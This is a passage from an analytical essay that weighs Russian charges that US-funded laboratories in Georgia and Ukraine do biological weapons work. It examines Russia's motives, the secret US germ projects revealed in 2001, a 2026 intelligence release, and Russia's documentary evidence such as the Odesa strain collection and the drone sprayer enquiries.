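He also writes that there can be "little question" that the Russian government knows the charges are false. His best evidence is that about 18 people from Russia, at least half of them government scientists, visited the Lugar Center between 2016 and 2019. Two of them worked in the laboratory during World Health Organization training, but three came to install equipment and the rest were on introductory visits, and none of this amounts to an inspection. Some Russian officials may believe the charges. If the account of Patrushev's report is accurate,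 the FSB told Russia's president much the same story that officials later told the public. The Soviet Union had also hidden its weapons programme in apparently civilian institutes, so officials who had served it might well suspect others of doing the same.

### Why Russia might press a false charge

The idea that Russia uses the laboratories to justify its invasion of Ukraine has the most direct support because Russian officials themselves linked the two. On 28 February 2022, four days into the war, the Russian embassy in Bosnia and Herzegovina described the invasion as an operation to remove Ukraine's unconventional weapons. It said the United States had "stuffed Ukraine with biolaboratories" that might be studying how to destroy Russians genetically. In April, Putin told lawmakers that the deployment of Western biolabs was one of several developments that had proved Russia's reaction "correct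 and timely". Nebenzia used the laboratories to justify the war at the Security Council on 13 May. A diplomat told Zanders that Russia had no interest in answers at the September consultative meeting and mainly wanted to justify the war and put Ukraine and the United States on the defensive.

All of these statements came after the invasion had begun. They show that Russia used the charge to defend the war, but not that it had prepared the charge to do so. In October 2018, Georgia's deputy representative at the UN had already described the allegations as "political groundwork for future aggressive actions". Shortly before that, Vladimir Shamanov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, had threatened "diplomatic and military measures" in response to the laboratories. In March 2022 an expert at Moscow's diplomatic university, speaking as a commentator, proposed firing cruise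 missiles at the Georgian laboratories if Georgia refused Russian inspectors.

A second theory, that Russia wants to detach its neighbours from the West, explains more of the campaign's history. Zanders thinks the campaign probably began in early 2008, when Russia was stoking tensions with Georgia, which it invaded later that year. The messages about Ukraine became more strident after the country moved towards the European Union in 2013 and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Aliyev, a researcher on Russian security policy, argues that Moscow wants to frighten local people and press governments into ending cooperation with Washington. He reports that in June 2018 Lavrov complained to Kazakhstan's foreign minister about American-built laboratories and an American logistics project on the Caspian Sea. The logistics project had nothing to do with germs, so the complaint suggests that the American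 presence bothered Moscow at least as much as the laboratories' work.

Pro-Russian politicians inside Ukraine used the story too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a Ukrainian opposition party claimed that American laboratories in the country had created the virus, according to Shelest and Parachini. The closures in India and Pakistan show that such pressure can work. The theory is a weaker explanation for Russian charges about laboratories in Africa and Latin America.

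The same facts are also consistent with Moscow sincerely resenting the laboratories while lying about what happens in them. In December 2015 Putin approved a national security strategy that listed the expanding network of "US military biological laboratories" near Russia among its concerns, and Leitenberg marks this passage as "not disinformation". Moscow also alleges that work on strains collected in former Soviet republics could reveal Russian military secrets to the United States.

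Many commentators have suggested that Russia made the accusations to distract attention from chemical attacks. In March 2018 Russian agents used a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, and in April Syrian forces, Russia's allies, attacked civilians in Douma with chlorine. Lentzos argues this from the order of events. Zakharova questioned the "real goals" of the laboratories within weeks of Britain blaming Russia for the Salisbury attack, and one day after President Trump threatened to fire missiles at Syria. On 4 September Britain announced arrest warrants for two Russian suspects, and Giorgadze held his news conference a week later.

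Kirillov's briefing on 4 October coincided with British and Dutch accusations that Russian spies had tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. According to press reports that Aliyev cites, Moscow announced the briefing in a hurry, probably after learning that the Dutch were about to disclose the expulsion of four Russians. Aliyev treats a remark by Shamanov as confirmation of this motive. Shamanov said that the West was blaming Russia "groundlessly for all sorts of Skripals" and proposed joint inspections, which reads more like a complaint about double standards than an admission.

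The timing makes deflection a reasonable explanation for the surge in 2018, which Leitenberg thinks was probably the heaviest year of the campaign. Deflection cannot explain why the campaign exists, because *Pravda* attacked the Georgian laboratory more than eight years before the Salisbury poisoning. Russia also faced so many accusations in 2018 that almost any statement by its officials would have come soon after one of them.

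Roffey and Tunemalm (2017), in *Biological Weapons Allegations*, also ask whether Russian officials were trying to discredit the United States for general political reasons or to win more domestic funding for research on biological defence. The second aim would fit Russia's military and security doctrines, which treat biological weapons as a threat. Lentzos also thinks the charges were probably aimed partly at a Russian audience. Neither source gives evidence that a Russian ministry used the laboratories to obtain a larger budget. There is better evidence of retaliation, at least in one episode. After the annual American report on treaty compliance questioned Russia's record, the Russian foreign ministry responded in July 2013 by expressing "very serious concerns" about the Pentagon's biological work near Russia's borders.

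### What a record of false charges can prove

These motives can coexist, and none of them shows whether a particular charge is true, because a government that wants to change the subject will use a true accusation if it has one.

Probability theory gives a more exact way to weigh the accuser's record. After an accusation, the odds that a country has a weapons programme equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the chance that the accuser would make the charge if the programme existed and divided by the chance that it would make the charge if there were no programme.

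Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a secret programme is 1 per cent before any accusation. If a careful accuser charges 80 per cent of guilty countries and 2 per cent of innocent ones, its charge would raise the chance to about 29 per cent. If an accuser charges 80 per cent of countries whether they are guilty or not, its charge would leave the chance at 1 per cent and would be evidence of neither guilt nor innocence. If Leitenberg is right that Russia would press its charge whatever the facts, governments should assess the laboratories much as they would have if Russia had made no charge.

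The Soviet charge that the United States had used biological weapons in Korea was false. But the United States did have an offensive biological weapons programme in the early 1950s, which declassified American documents describe, so it would have been wrong to infer from the lie that no programme existed.

Leitenberg set out to collect false charges, so his list also cannot be used to estimate how often Russian charges are true. It does show that Soviet and Russian officials have repeatedly made such accusations without good evidence, which is a sound reason to seek corroboration before believing a new one.

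The record of false charges matters most when a claim depends on the accuser's credibility. Giorgadze conceded that the friends who had supplied his files might have "various political aims" and that he did not have enough material for official allegations. Three weeks later, Kirillov presented the contents as fact. The accuser's credibility matters much less for papers whose authenticity the accused governments accept, since anyone can read those and judge whether they describe weapons work. The BBC did so with Giorgadze's documents in 2018 and found that they were genuine and described an ordinary hepatitis C treatment programme.

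The record of false charges matters least for Russia's more modest claim, that the accused governments have questions to answer, because that claim rests mainly on facts Washington does not dispute.

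## The case that secrecy and weak oversight earned the suspicion

Some people who reject Russia's weapons charge still think Washington brought part of the suspicion on itself. They argue that a government that does defensive work in secret, or supervises it badly, gives its accusers material and makes its denials harder to believe. Their best evidence comes from outside Georgia and Ukraine. On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly copied several of the steps a country would take to make a biological weapon.

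### The secret projects revealed in 2001

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) traced the work back to the Clinton administration and reported that President Bush's officials intended to expand it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) started one project, Clear Vision, in 1997. CIA officials feared that somebody was selling a small Soviet-designed bomb that releases germs in a fine mist. When they failed to find or buy one, the agency built a copy and tested how well it spread its contents in different atmospheric conditions. The copy carried a harmless substitute for germs and had no fuse.

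At about the same time, in a project called Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to show how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that they apparently also wanted to learn whether such a small plant gives off signs that would reveal it. The factory, too, made only harmless substitutes.

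The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency ran Project Jefferson, which included a plan to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a 1997 journal article. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers against anthrax and wanted to know whether its vaccine would work against the modified strain. Russia had repeatedly promised a sample but never sent one. Nobody in the United States had yet made the strain when the newspaper published its story.

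Officials disagreed about the copied bomb because the exception for protective purposes in Article I of the BWC covers germs and toxins, but not weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile ends. The CIA's lawyers considered the bomb legal because the agency's intention was defensive, and a White House lawyer who led a review by several departments agreed. Officials argued about it again after the tests ended in 2000 and reached no consensus. A State Department official held that the treaty forbids building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason.

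The State Department's reading is closer to the treaty's wording. Soviet engineers designed the bomb to spread disease, and a copy has the same design even if its builder only wants to measure it. But a device without a fuse is arguably not a weapon, and a government that is allowed to develop protection needs to know what it is protecting against.

The anthrax plan was easier to defend because it fell under the part of Article I that covers purpose and quantity. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke told reporters that the treaty allows "small, limited quantities" of an agent for protective study. According to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001), a US government record of her briefing, she could not yet define how much that was.

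Experts outside the government disagreed too. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the work, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal".

The United States had also left Clear Vision out of its yearly declarations to the other members, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Clear Vision*. Russia later accused Ukraine of the same kind of omission. Oversight inside the government was poor too. Miller and colleagues learned that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the Nevada factory, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. One of his former senior officials conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking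 that the projects kept the country's treaty promises.

Clarke insisted that the work had gone through legal reviews, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. Her account and the newspaper's can both be largely right, because lawyers could approve each project separately without anybody reviewing them together. A rival would consider them together, and a germ bomb, a germ factory and a hardier germ are most of what a weapons programme needs. Russia's reading of the treaty, under which separate projects can add up to a breach, fits the American projects of 2001 much better than anything either side has described in Ukraine.

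The revelation also cast doubt on Washington's reasons for rejecting the inspection protocol that July. The draft would probably have let inspectors into the Ohio laboratory that was to make the anthrax strain. Administration officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. When a reporter asked Clarke whether the projects were connected to the rejection, she said "Absolutely not", though she also said the protocol would have revealed information about American defences.

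### How defensive work can alarm a rival

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then prepares in turn, leaving both less safe. The problem is worse when defence and attack look alike. An anti-aircraft gun is easy to tell from a bomber, but testing a vaccine against a new germ requires having the germ, which someone making a weapon from it would also need.

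The anthrax plan is a small example. The Russian scientists said their experiment was peaceful and meant to show what happened when two microbes found side by side in nature crossed. The Pentagon saw that the resulting strain resisted Russia's own vaccine, at least in hamsters, and decided to make it. The CIA had earlier drawn up a similar plan but hesitated because it had no specific report that anybody was trying to weaponize the strain. A Russian experiment that may have been innocent thus led the United States to plan one it regarded as innocent, which gave Russian officers their own reason to worry.

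Some Clinton officials had foreseen this. They told the reporters that outsiders might take the projects for a secret return to germ weapons, and that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same work. A European official told Brugger much the same and added that the revelations would make it easier for other governments to pass off their own work as legitimate defence.

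American history partly supports the worry. Between 1941 and 1969, secret military work to assess the biological threat grew into a programme that stockpiled weapons and produced few medical defences. After President Nixon gave up germ weapons, the army's defensive work became mostly unclassified medical research. The change of policy matters more here than the change in secrecy, but the earlier period shows that a government that sets out to study a threat may end up building the weapons itself.

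Two arms-control scholars also doubted that such research makes people much safer. *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?* (Rosenberg and Leitenberg, 2001), a newspaper commentary published two days after the revelation, argued that no defensive measure can protect civilian populations from biological weapons. If so, a state that explores new threats attracts suspicion and gains little protection for its civilians. The commentary probably overstated the point, since vaccines and antibiotics help against some agents, and the Pentagon's immediate concern was soldiers. Leitenberg is the same historian whose chronology of false Russian charges now supports the American defence, so he evidently saw no contradiction in criticising Washington's germ research and thinking that Moscow lies about it.

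Leonard thought the experiments might be justified, depending on the details, but said the government should do them where scientists and the public could examine them. He argued that when outsiders discover a secret programme, they ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and choose the harshest interpretation.

Secrecy has a real defence, though. Many officials in both administrations feared that declarations and inspections would show enemies where the United States was weakest. If the anthrax vaccine had failed the planned test, for example, an attacker could have learned from a published result which strain to use.

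The events after September 2001 also fit poorly with the idea that secrecy caused the later accusations. European governments stayed publicly silent about the projects, and a week later the attacks on New York and Washington drew attention elsewhere. Russia's campaign took shape only years afterwards, and its main targets were laboratories listed on embassy websites. Leonard offered a better explanation when he told Brugger that arguable treaty violations don't become big issues "unless they are picked up by some party for rather extraneous reasons". On this view, secrecy gives accusers material, but they use it because of some other quarrel.

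The 2001 projects still matter to fair-minded outsiders. Clarke said that the Nevada factory belonged to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also distributed the money for the laboratories in the former Soviet Union. A Kazakh or Indian diplomat who knows this has some reason, largely unrelated to Russia, to want more than the agency's word, though the connection is not evidence that the agency did anything similar abroad.

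### The American release of June 2026

Twenty-five years later, the head of American intelligence supplied material for the accusation. On 11 May 2026 Tulsi Gabbard announced that her office was investigating more than 120 foreign laboratories that had received American money. Later that month she announced that she would resign on 30 June to care for her sick husband. On 12 June she published what she described as the results of a months-long search of intelligence files.

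In *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard said the laboratories were in more than 30 countries, including Ukraine. She said that people in power had "knowingly withheld" evidence of their existence and funding from Americans. She accused Anthony Fauci and members of President Biden's national security team of lying about the laboratories and threatening those who told the truth. She also said that many of the laboratories had worked with dangerous and highly contagious germs. In some cases, she said, this included gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, "with very little visibility or oversight". She had ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more information about the laboratories.

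The immediate dispute was within the United States. A 2025 executive order by President Trump restricted federal funding for gain-of-function research, and Gabbard presented her search as part of carrying out that order. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard says US funds 120 biomedical labs in over 30 countries* (2026) noted that one day earlier Senator Rand Paul had released documents alleging that Fauci used his intelligence contacts to influence the debate over the origins of COVID-19.

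Gabbard's evidence was four slides, published as ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), all about Ukraine. Their page numbers (10, 2, 3 and 5) suggest that they came from longer presentations. The first contains part of an intelligence assessment of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv, most of it blacked out. *US Funded More Than 40 Biolabs in Ukraine, Declassified Documents Show* (2026), from the American broadcaster NTD, quotes the readable parts. The analysts thought that the institute "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens" and was almost certainly still vulnerable to seizure, damage and "information operations", their term for propaganda. They reported that it had safety and security deficiencies as recently as 2019, most notably in rooms where staff handled *Brucella*, bacteria that cause disease in livestock and people.

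The second slide, headed "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported", lists germs including anthrax, plague, Ebola and Marburg. It also mentions American training for Ukrainian scientists and the "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era" (BW means biological warfare or biological weapons). The third gives U.S. spending on four laboratories, about $9.25 million in total, and names the contractors. The fourth, titled "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry", notes that the United States paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genomes of bird flu and other viruses.

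Gabbard's supporters said she had been right in 2022, when critics accused her of echoing Moscow for raising concerns about the Ukrainian laboratories. Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* reported their complaint that people had unfairly dismissed legitimate questions about what the laboratories did and who supervised them. They also raised safety concerns. Legal Insurrection's *Gabbard Reveals Declassified Records of U.S.-Funded Biolabs Abroad*, a sympathetic commentary on a conservative American blog, conceded that the slides contain no evidence of weapons development but argued that dangerous germs and controversial experiments need strict oversight anyway.

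The sharpest criticism came from the Pandora Report (2026), the newsletter of George Mason University's biodefence programme, which said that none of the slides came from a finished intelligence product and that nothing in them supported Gabbard's allegations. It described the Kharkiv assessment as a draft memo that still had unresolved comments in its margins, which the office had blacked out. It called the map of Ukraine "grossly inaccurate" and credited Laura Loomer, a right-wing American activist, with noticing that the last two slides came straight from a Russian briefing. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the whole release a "nothing burger".

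The newsletter is openly hostile to Gabbard, but readers can check some of its points. Kutielieva and Tyshchenko's *Kyiv comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs" in Ukraine* found that the map misplaces Kyiv, shows the region of Zakarpattia as a city, and includes laboratories in Russian-occupied Crimea.

Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected Gabbard's claims as groundless the next day. It said the laboratories were diagnostic, scientific or reference laboratories in the public health and veterinary systems, and that the cooperation was "entirely unrelated to any military objectives". It also pointed out that Ukraine had given the treaty's other members full data on the programmes at the 2022 consultations, and asked people to rely on the outcome of those consultations. That argument was weaker than it sounded, because seven governments had said at the end of the consultations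 that Russia's questions remained unresolved.

### Funding, risky research and weapons

Much of the argument over the release came from treating three claims as one: that the United States paid for the laboratories, that their research was reckless, and that somebody was making weapons. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the first can be true without the second, and both can be true without the third.

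The claim about funding is true, and the funding in Ukraine was already public. The Pentagon said in a 2022 document that it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, as NTD noted in its report on the release. The four laboratories on Gabbard's cost slide account for less than a twentieth of that sum. The slide cites an embassy website for the permit status of two of them, so that information was already public too. Intelligence officials gave no details about laboratories outside Ukraine, so the public had no list against which to check the larger figure of 120.

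Gabbard's supporters still have an understandable grievance. In 2022 the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, denied that there was a weapons programme and called the story Russian disinformation. Because "biolab" can mean either an ordinary diagnostic laboratory or a place where people make weapons, a listener who had the first meaning in mind could easily have thought she was denying that the laboratories existed.

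The evidence of risky research is thinner than the press release suggests. Gabbard named no laboratory that had done gain-of-function work and described no such experiment. Gain-of-function work doesn't appear in the text of the slides either. The closest item is the study of virus genomes, which can mean reading them without altering them. Legal Insurrection nonetheless wrote that gain-of-function work "certainly was conducted".

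Risk can also mean that germs might escape or somebody might steal them. On this kind of risk, the *Brucella* finding is the best evidence in the release for the view that weak oversight earned some suspicion. By 2019 the Pentagon's agreement with Ukraine was 14 years old, and American analysts were still recording poor safety at an institute that had received American help. The programme existed to correct such faults, and the analysts noted that the institute had modernised some areas, so one finding doesn't prove general neglect. But it supports the safety objection that Russian diplomats raise alongside the weapons charge.

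Gabbard's office did not claim that anyone was developing weapons, as Kyiv Post pointed out, but the wording of the slides made it easy to think so. The slides use "BW" for Russia's accusation, for germs left over from the Soviet period and for American companies that work on defence. A hurried reader who sees "BW" beside a list of Ukrainian laboratories will conclude that the laboratories were developing weapons.

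### How Russia used the release

Russian state media drew that conclusion within hours. RT said on 12 June that the documents "confirm" that the laboratories were working with potential biological weapons. The version that survives as Russia Herald's *US publishes docs on dangerous Ukrainian biolabs* has two sentences of news, then a line saying that details would come later. Christopher Miller, a *Financial Times* journalist, accused Gabbard of "delivering a gift to the Kremlin".

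A week later the Russian defence ministry cited the release as further evidence that Ukraine had broken the treaty. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who now commands the troops Kirillov used to lead, said that others had dismissed Russia's claims as disinformation but that the American documents had changed the situation. He said the map showed laboratories whose studies involved plague, anthrax and Ebola, among other diseases. The slide with the map calls the laboratories a "repository" for such germs, which describes what they stored. At the same briefing Rtishchev said that Russia had obtained more wartime papers, and claimed that some research was done in secret with limited access for Ukrainian staff.

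If Loomer and the Pandora Report are right about the origin of the last two slides, Russian officials made the charts. Gabbard's office put its logo on them, and Russian officials then cited her release as American confirmation. In that case, Moscow and Washington are not independent sources for this part of the evidence.

Konstantin Vorontsov, the Russian diplomat, raised the release at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. Sputnik's sister agency RIA Novosti reported that he called it an admission that Washington had for years financed "potentially risky" experiments with viruses in more than 120 laboratories. Gabbard had said that many of the laboratories had worked with dangerous germs and that some of the work was gain-of-function research. Vorontsov extended this to all of them and said it supported Moscow's complaints about a military biological programme. He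 had made nearly the same charge there a year earlier, so it did not depend on the American documents, but he could now cite an American official.

His claim about a biological weapons store in Odesa concerned the central reference laboratory of the city's anti-plague institute. Sputnik reported that he based it on what Gabbard had presented on 11 May and 12 June. The closest wording in the text of the slides is a line about storing "BW Pathogens from Soviet Era", under a heading about all of the 40-odd laboratories. The entry for the Odesa laboratory gives the cost, the contractors and the date of its permit to work with pathogens, 13 September 2010. Even if the storage line refers to Odesa, it describes old Soviet strains in a freezer, which an anti-plague institute would be expected to have.

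## Do the documents show weapons work?

Russia's written case consists mostly of documents: an agreement, project descriptions, a Ukrainian inspection report, an ethics form, an American patent and an enquiry that a Ukrainian company sent to a drone maker. Russia's October 2022 complaint to the Security Council came with a 310-page dossier. Lentzos found that the dossier contained the same evidence Russia had given the treaty's members in September, when it argued its points in a series of working papers. The United States mostly answered that Russia had misdescribed documents, many of them public. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the documents mean than about whether they are real.

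### What would count as evidence

Whether the treaty allows work on a dangerous germ depends on the work's purpose, so finding the germ in a freezer doesn't show that a laboratory is making weapons. Other findings would be stronger evidence. A weapons maker needs germs in bulk and the equipment to grow, dry and mill them, while a diagnostic laboratory works from small tubes. Experiments on how long a germ survives in the air, or on which droplet size reaches deepest into the lungs, have few uses in public health. Sprayers, munitions and trials of how an agent spreads would suggest plans to deliver it as a weapon. Concealment would also be evidence, since a laboratory with a peaceful purpose has little reason to keep whole projects out of declarations and scientific journals.

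None of these findings would prove weapons work by itself. The CIA secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb in the late 1990s, and its lawyers still considered the work defensive. But without any such evidence, a weapons accusation would have very little support.

Some Russian arguments require much less evidence. Under what the Moscow think tank RIAC calls the Russian interpretation, a strain collection, a survey of infected animals and funding from a foreign defence ministry could together amount to a breach. But a network set up purely to watch for dangerous diseases would have all three.

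### Deaths in Georgia and blood samples in Ukraine

The gravest allegation is that 73 people died in secret tests at the Lugar Center in Georgia. SSPC's *Biological Disinformation* collects Interfax reports of the argument that Kirillov, the Russian general, made for it in October 2018. The patients had taken Sovaldi, a drug made by the American company Gilead. Russia had registered the drug, and Kirillov said its clinical trials had recorded no deaths. He inferred that the centre had instead tested either a highly toxic chemical or a lethal germ on the patients "under the guise of treatment".

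Giorgadze's reasoning ignored the disease that Sovaldi treats, hepatitis C, a viral infection that can destroy the liver over many years. Amiran Gamkrelidze, the head of Georgia's disease control agency, did not deny that several dozen patients had died early in the national treatment programme. He said that they had died of other illnesses and because they had sought help late, and that the deaths had not come within a short period. He said the document Giorgadze had produced was a record of patient monitoring and was not secret. He also said the programme cured 98 per cent of its patients. The BBC checked the files and found an ordinary treatment programme, which supports his account.

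A count of deaths means little without the number of people treated and how ill they were when they started, and the reports of Kirillov's briefing give neither. The 24 deaths he dated to December 2015 would still deserve a proper answer, and a table of monthly deaths and patients would provide one. Georgian officials weakened their case by also denying that the United States funded the laboratory. The denial may have been accurate about running costs, but it sounded evasive because Washington had paid for the building and an American army unit was a tenant there. Vladimir Putin was more cautious than his general, and two weeks after the briefing he called the reports alarming but said he would not judge how reliable they were.

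Kirillov used the same kind of inference about Ukraine in a briefing that Nebenzia (2022) circulated at the UN as *Letter dated 1 April 2022 from the Permanent Representative*. His inference concerned UP-8, an American-funded project on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, hantaviruses and leptospirosis. Kirillov conceded that the research programme involved "only a standard blood sampling procedure". But the head of an ethics committee had signed a document in June 2019 that mentioned unknown risks to participants, concealed their identities, and required researchers to report any participant's death within 24 hours. Kirillov asked why anyone would need such rules for a blood test, and said he could not rule out that researchers had been infecting volunteers.

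Ethics committees require ordinary medical studies to hide participants' names, which protects their privacy. They also require researchers to report any death quickly, whatever its cause, so that somebody independent can check whether the study was to blame. The form would contain the same wording if the study's worst risk were a bruised arm. Kirillov did not identify any infected volunteer or unexplained illness, and he produced no record of anyone receiving a germ.

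### The germ collection in Odesa

Russia's strongest evidence on quantity is a report by Ukrainian health ministry experts, who inspected the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa on 27 and 28 December 2018. Russia's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance* (2022) lists 422 "storage units" of cholera and 32 of anthrax at the institute. Russia argued that the range and volume of germs cast doubt on any peaceful purpose, because Ukraine had had no mass outbreaks of either disease in recent years. Russia's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) gives fuller figures from the same inspection.

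| Germ | Strains in the national collection | Storage units in the institute's store |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera | 422 | 497 |
| Tularaemia | 189 | 149 |
| Anthrax | 32 | 32 |
| Brucellosis | 11 | 279 |

The fuller figures weaken the charge. The number 422 refers to cholera strains, and the store held only slightly more units than that. It held one unit per strain of anthrax. This is the pattern of a reference library, which keeps small amounts of many variants so that staff can compare them with samples from patients or water. Each tube holds enough to start a culture but far too little for an attack. Someone stockpiling a weapon would choose one or two strains and grow them in bulk.

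Brucellosis doesn't fit the pattern, with about 25 units per strain, though Russia did not single it out. The tularaemia figures look wrong because there are fewer units than strains. Russia also asked Ukraine to explain "more than two thousand storage units" at the institute. The units in the table add up to 957, and the inspectors counted another 596 items, including tick-borne encephalitis viruses, in eight freezing containers outside the national collection, for a total of 1,553. The total passes two thousand only if the 654 strains are added, which would count the same material twice.

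The inspectors themselves made serious criticisms. The institute had no documents on the condition of its strains and could not justify keeping so many tubes of the same strains at different passages (a passage is a fresh culture grown from an older one). Some of the stock came from Bioprom, a defunct Odesa company, and had been used in diagnostic or immunological products. A joint order of June 2002 required the institute and the company to set up a commission to decide which of these strains were worth keeping, but nobody did the work.

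Sixteen years of unsorted tubes, some containing dangerous germs, is a safety failure, and it supports the criticism that American funding did not ensure good supervision. It is poor evidence of a weapons programme, whose staff would need to know exactly what its strains could do. Russia found it suspicious that only one of the institute's three studies in 2018 used the living collection. A hidden programme could explain this, but neglect of the archive explains it better.

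Russia also argued that the projects covered the wrong diseases for a health programme. Ukraine was struggling with measles, rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis, while the projects dealt with Crimean-Congo fever, hantaviruses, anthrax and tularaemia. To support the comparison, Russia submitted a paper on public health in Ukraine, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022). The mismatch is real, but the programme's declared purpose explains it. The Pentagon was paying to secure and detect possible weapons agents, so its list of priorities contains them. Other donors and the Ukrainian health service were responsible for measles.

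The sharper point in the paper to Ukraine is that the Pentagon funded a project on glanders, a bacterial disease of horses that can infect people, although nobody had ever recorded a case in Ukraine. A country needs a working test before it can be sure a disease is absent, but it would have been fair to ask Ukraine why the project was a priority. Russia muddled the question by describing a project called TAP-6 as a study of swine fever in wild boar on one page of its paper and as a study of the germ that causes glanders on the next.

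### Birds, bats, insects and drones

The claim that scientists in Ukraine studied ways to spread disease is based mainly on two projects, UP-4 and P-781. Russia said the projects were studies of how migratory birds could spread influenza and Newcastle disease, a poultry infection, and how bats could spread plague, brucellosis and coronaviruses, among other germs. It described the animals as possible "delivery means" and noted that the projects covered areas near the Russian border and parts of Russia.

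In a written reply summarised in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022), the United States said that the bird projects collected data on diseases that migrating birds already carry. They were part of a long-term effort, encouraged by the World Health Organization, to understand how bird flu moves around the world. The Intercept had already found that a bat project Kirillov presented was a proposal for routine surveillance. At the Security Council in October 2022, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, added that infected wild animals would threaten Ukraine and the rest of Europe as much as anyone else, and her Albanian colleague asked how mosquitoes would tell Russians from Ukrainians.

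The jokes have a serious point, because a weapon that its owner cannot aim is a bad weapon. They don't quite answer Russia, though, since knowledge of migration routes could in principle help an attacker who did not mind the risk. Surveillance differs from weapons work in what the scientists do to the animals. Catching a bird, swabbing it and letting it go helps a health ministry learn which diseases are coming. Infecting birds and tracking where they carry the disease would be quite different, and so would altering a virus to survive better in them. Russia's papers describe an interest in how diseases spread, which both kinds of work share, but they describe no experiments that infected birds or altered a virus in these ways.

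Russia's own figures also make the swine fever project look less odd. Russia complained that the project studied wild boar in regions bordering Russia and Belarus, and in the same paper put its losses from African swine fever between 2008 and 2021 at more than 47 billion roubles. A country with that disease just across its border has an obvious reason to test boar on its own side.

The mosquito exhibit is more disturbing to read, but it has no visible link to Ukraine. In March 2015 the US patent office issued patent 8,967,029 for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes over enemy troops. The description recommends sickness as a military tool. An inventor can patent a device without having built it, because American law requires a description that would let a skilled person make it. Russia wrongly argued that somebody must already have developed the drone, since the law requires a complete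 description of the "actual machine". According to Quinn, the United States replied that a patent gives no permission to produce anything and only lets its owner stop others from doing certain things with the invention. It added that Russia and other members had issued similar patents.

Russia does have a smaller legal point here. Article IV of the BWC requires members to prohibit and prevent forbidden weapons on their territory, and granting a patent for a germ-spreading drone fits poorly with that duty. The United States partly conceded this in its reply by suggesting further talks on how patent offices should handle such applications.

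The exhibit with the fewest obvious innocent explanations concerns another drone. According to Kirillov, the Ukrainian company Motor Sich asked the Turkish maker of the Bayraktar on 15 December 2021 whether its aircraft could carry aerosol sprayers that held more than 20 litres. He said the drones could fly up to 300 kilometres and would threaten Russia "if equipped with containers filled with biological formulations". He concluded that Kyiv was developing a means of delivering biological weapons.

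That conclusion depends on the word "if". As Kirillov described it, the enquiry did not mention germs or any laboratory, and it was a question to a supplier, not a design. Drones with tanks spray crops and disinfectant, though few people would choose a long-range military aircraft for either job, and the enquiry could have had another military purpose. A reply from the manufacturer, an order or a spraying trial would make the evidence stronger. Droplet size would be the most useful detail, because crop sprayers produce drops much too large to reach the lungs. Kirillov gave the tank's capacity but not the droplet size. Ukraine and the United States rejected the claim in September along with the rest of the Russian case.

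Nebenzia told the Council in October that on 9 March Russian troops had also recovered containers in the Kherson region that could be used to spray biological agents. The United Nations summary of his speech does not mention any trace of a biological agent in them. A great deal of farm equipment can also spray, so a laboratory test of the residue would have been better evidence than the containers themselves.

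### Secrecy clauses and destroyed stocks

Russia's argument about concealment starts with the 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and the Ukrainian health ministry, which Russia described to the treaty's members in two different ways. In its questions to the United States, results and information about the work become "sensitive by default" under Article VII, and Ukraine must hand over copies of all the strains it collects. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022), the results "may" be restricted, and Ukraine sends strains on request. The milder version adds that when the Pentagon marks information as restricted, Ukraine must withdraw it from public sources and let as few specialists as possible see it.

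Even on the milder version, Russia has a reasonable complaint. The clause allows a foreign defence ministry to decide what Ukraine may publish about germs in Ukraine. Some secrecy makes sense in a programme that surveys badly guarded freezers, because a public list of weak sites would help thieves, but the ministry's description covers research results as well as security arrangements.

How the two governments used the secrecy clause matters more than what it allowed. They had described much of the work on public websites and in congressional hearings, and the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022), a briefing for American legislators, adds yearly budget requests to the public record. The governments therefore mostly did not use the clause to hide the projects Russia complains about, though other projects may have stayed secret.

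The Russian argument about strains is openly hypothetical. The ministry wrote that the agreement would create the "legal prerequisites" for a breach if the Americans asked for strains for their unusual virulence or antibiotic resistance, but it cited no such request.

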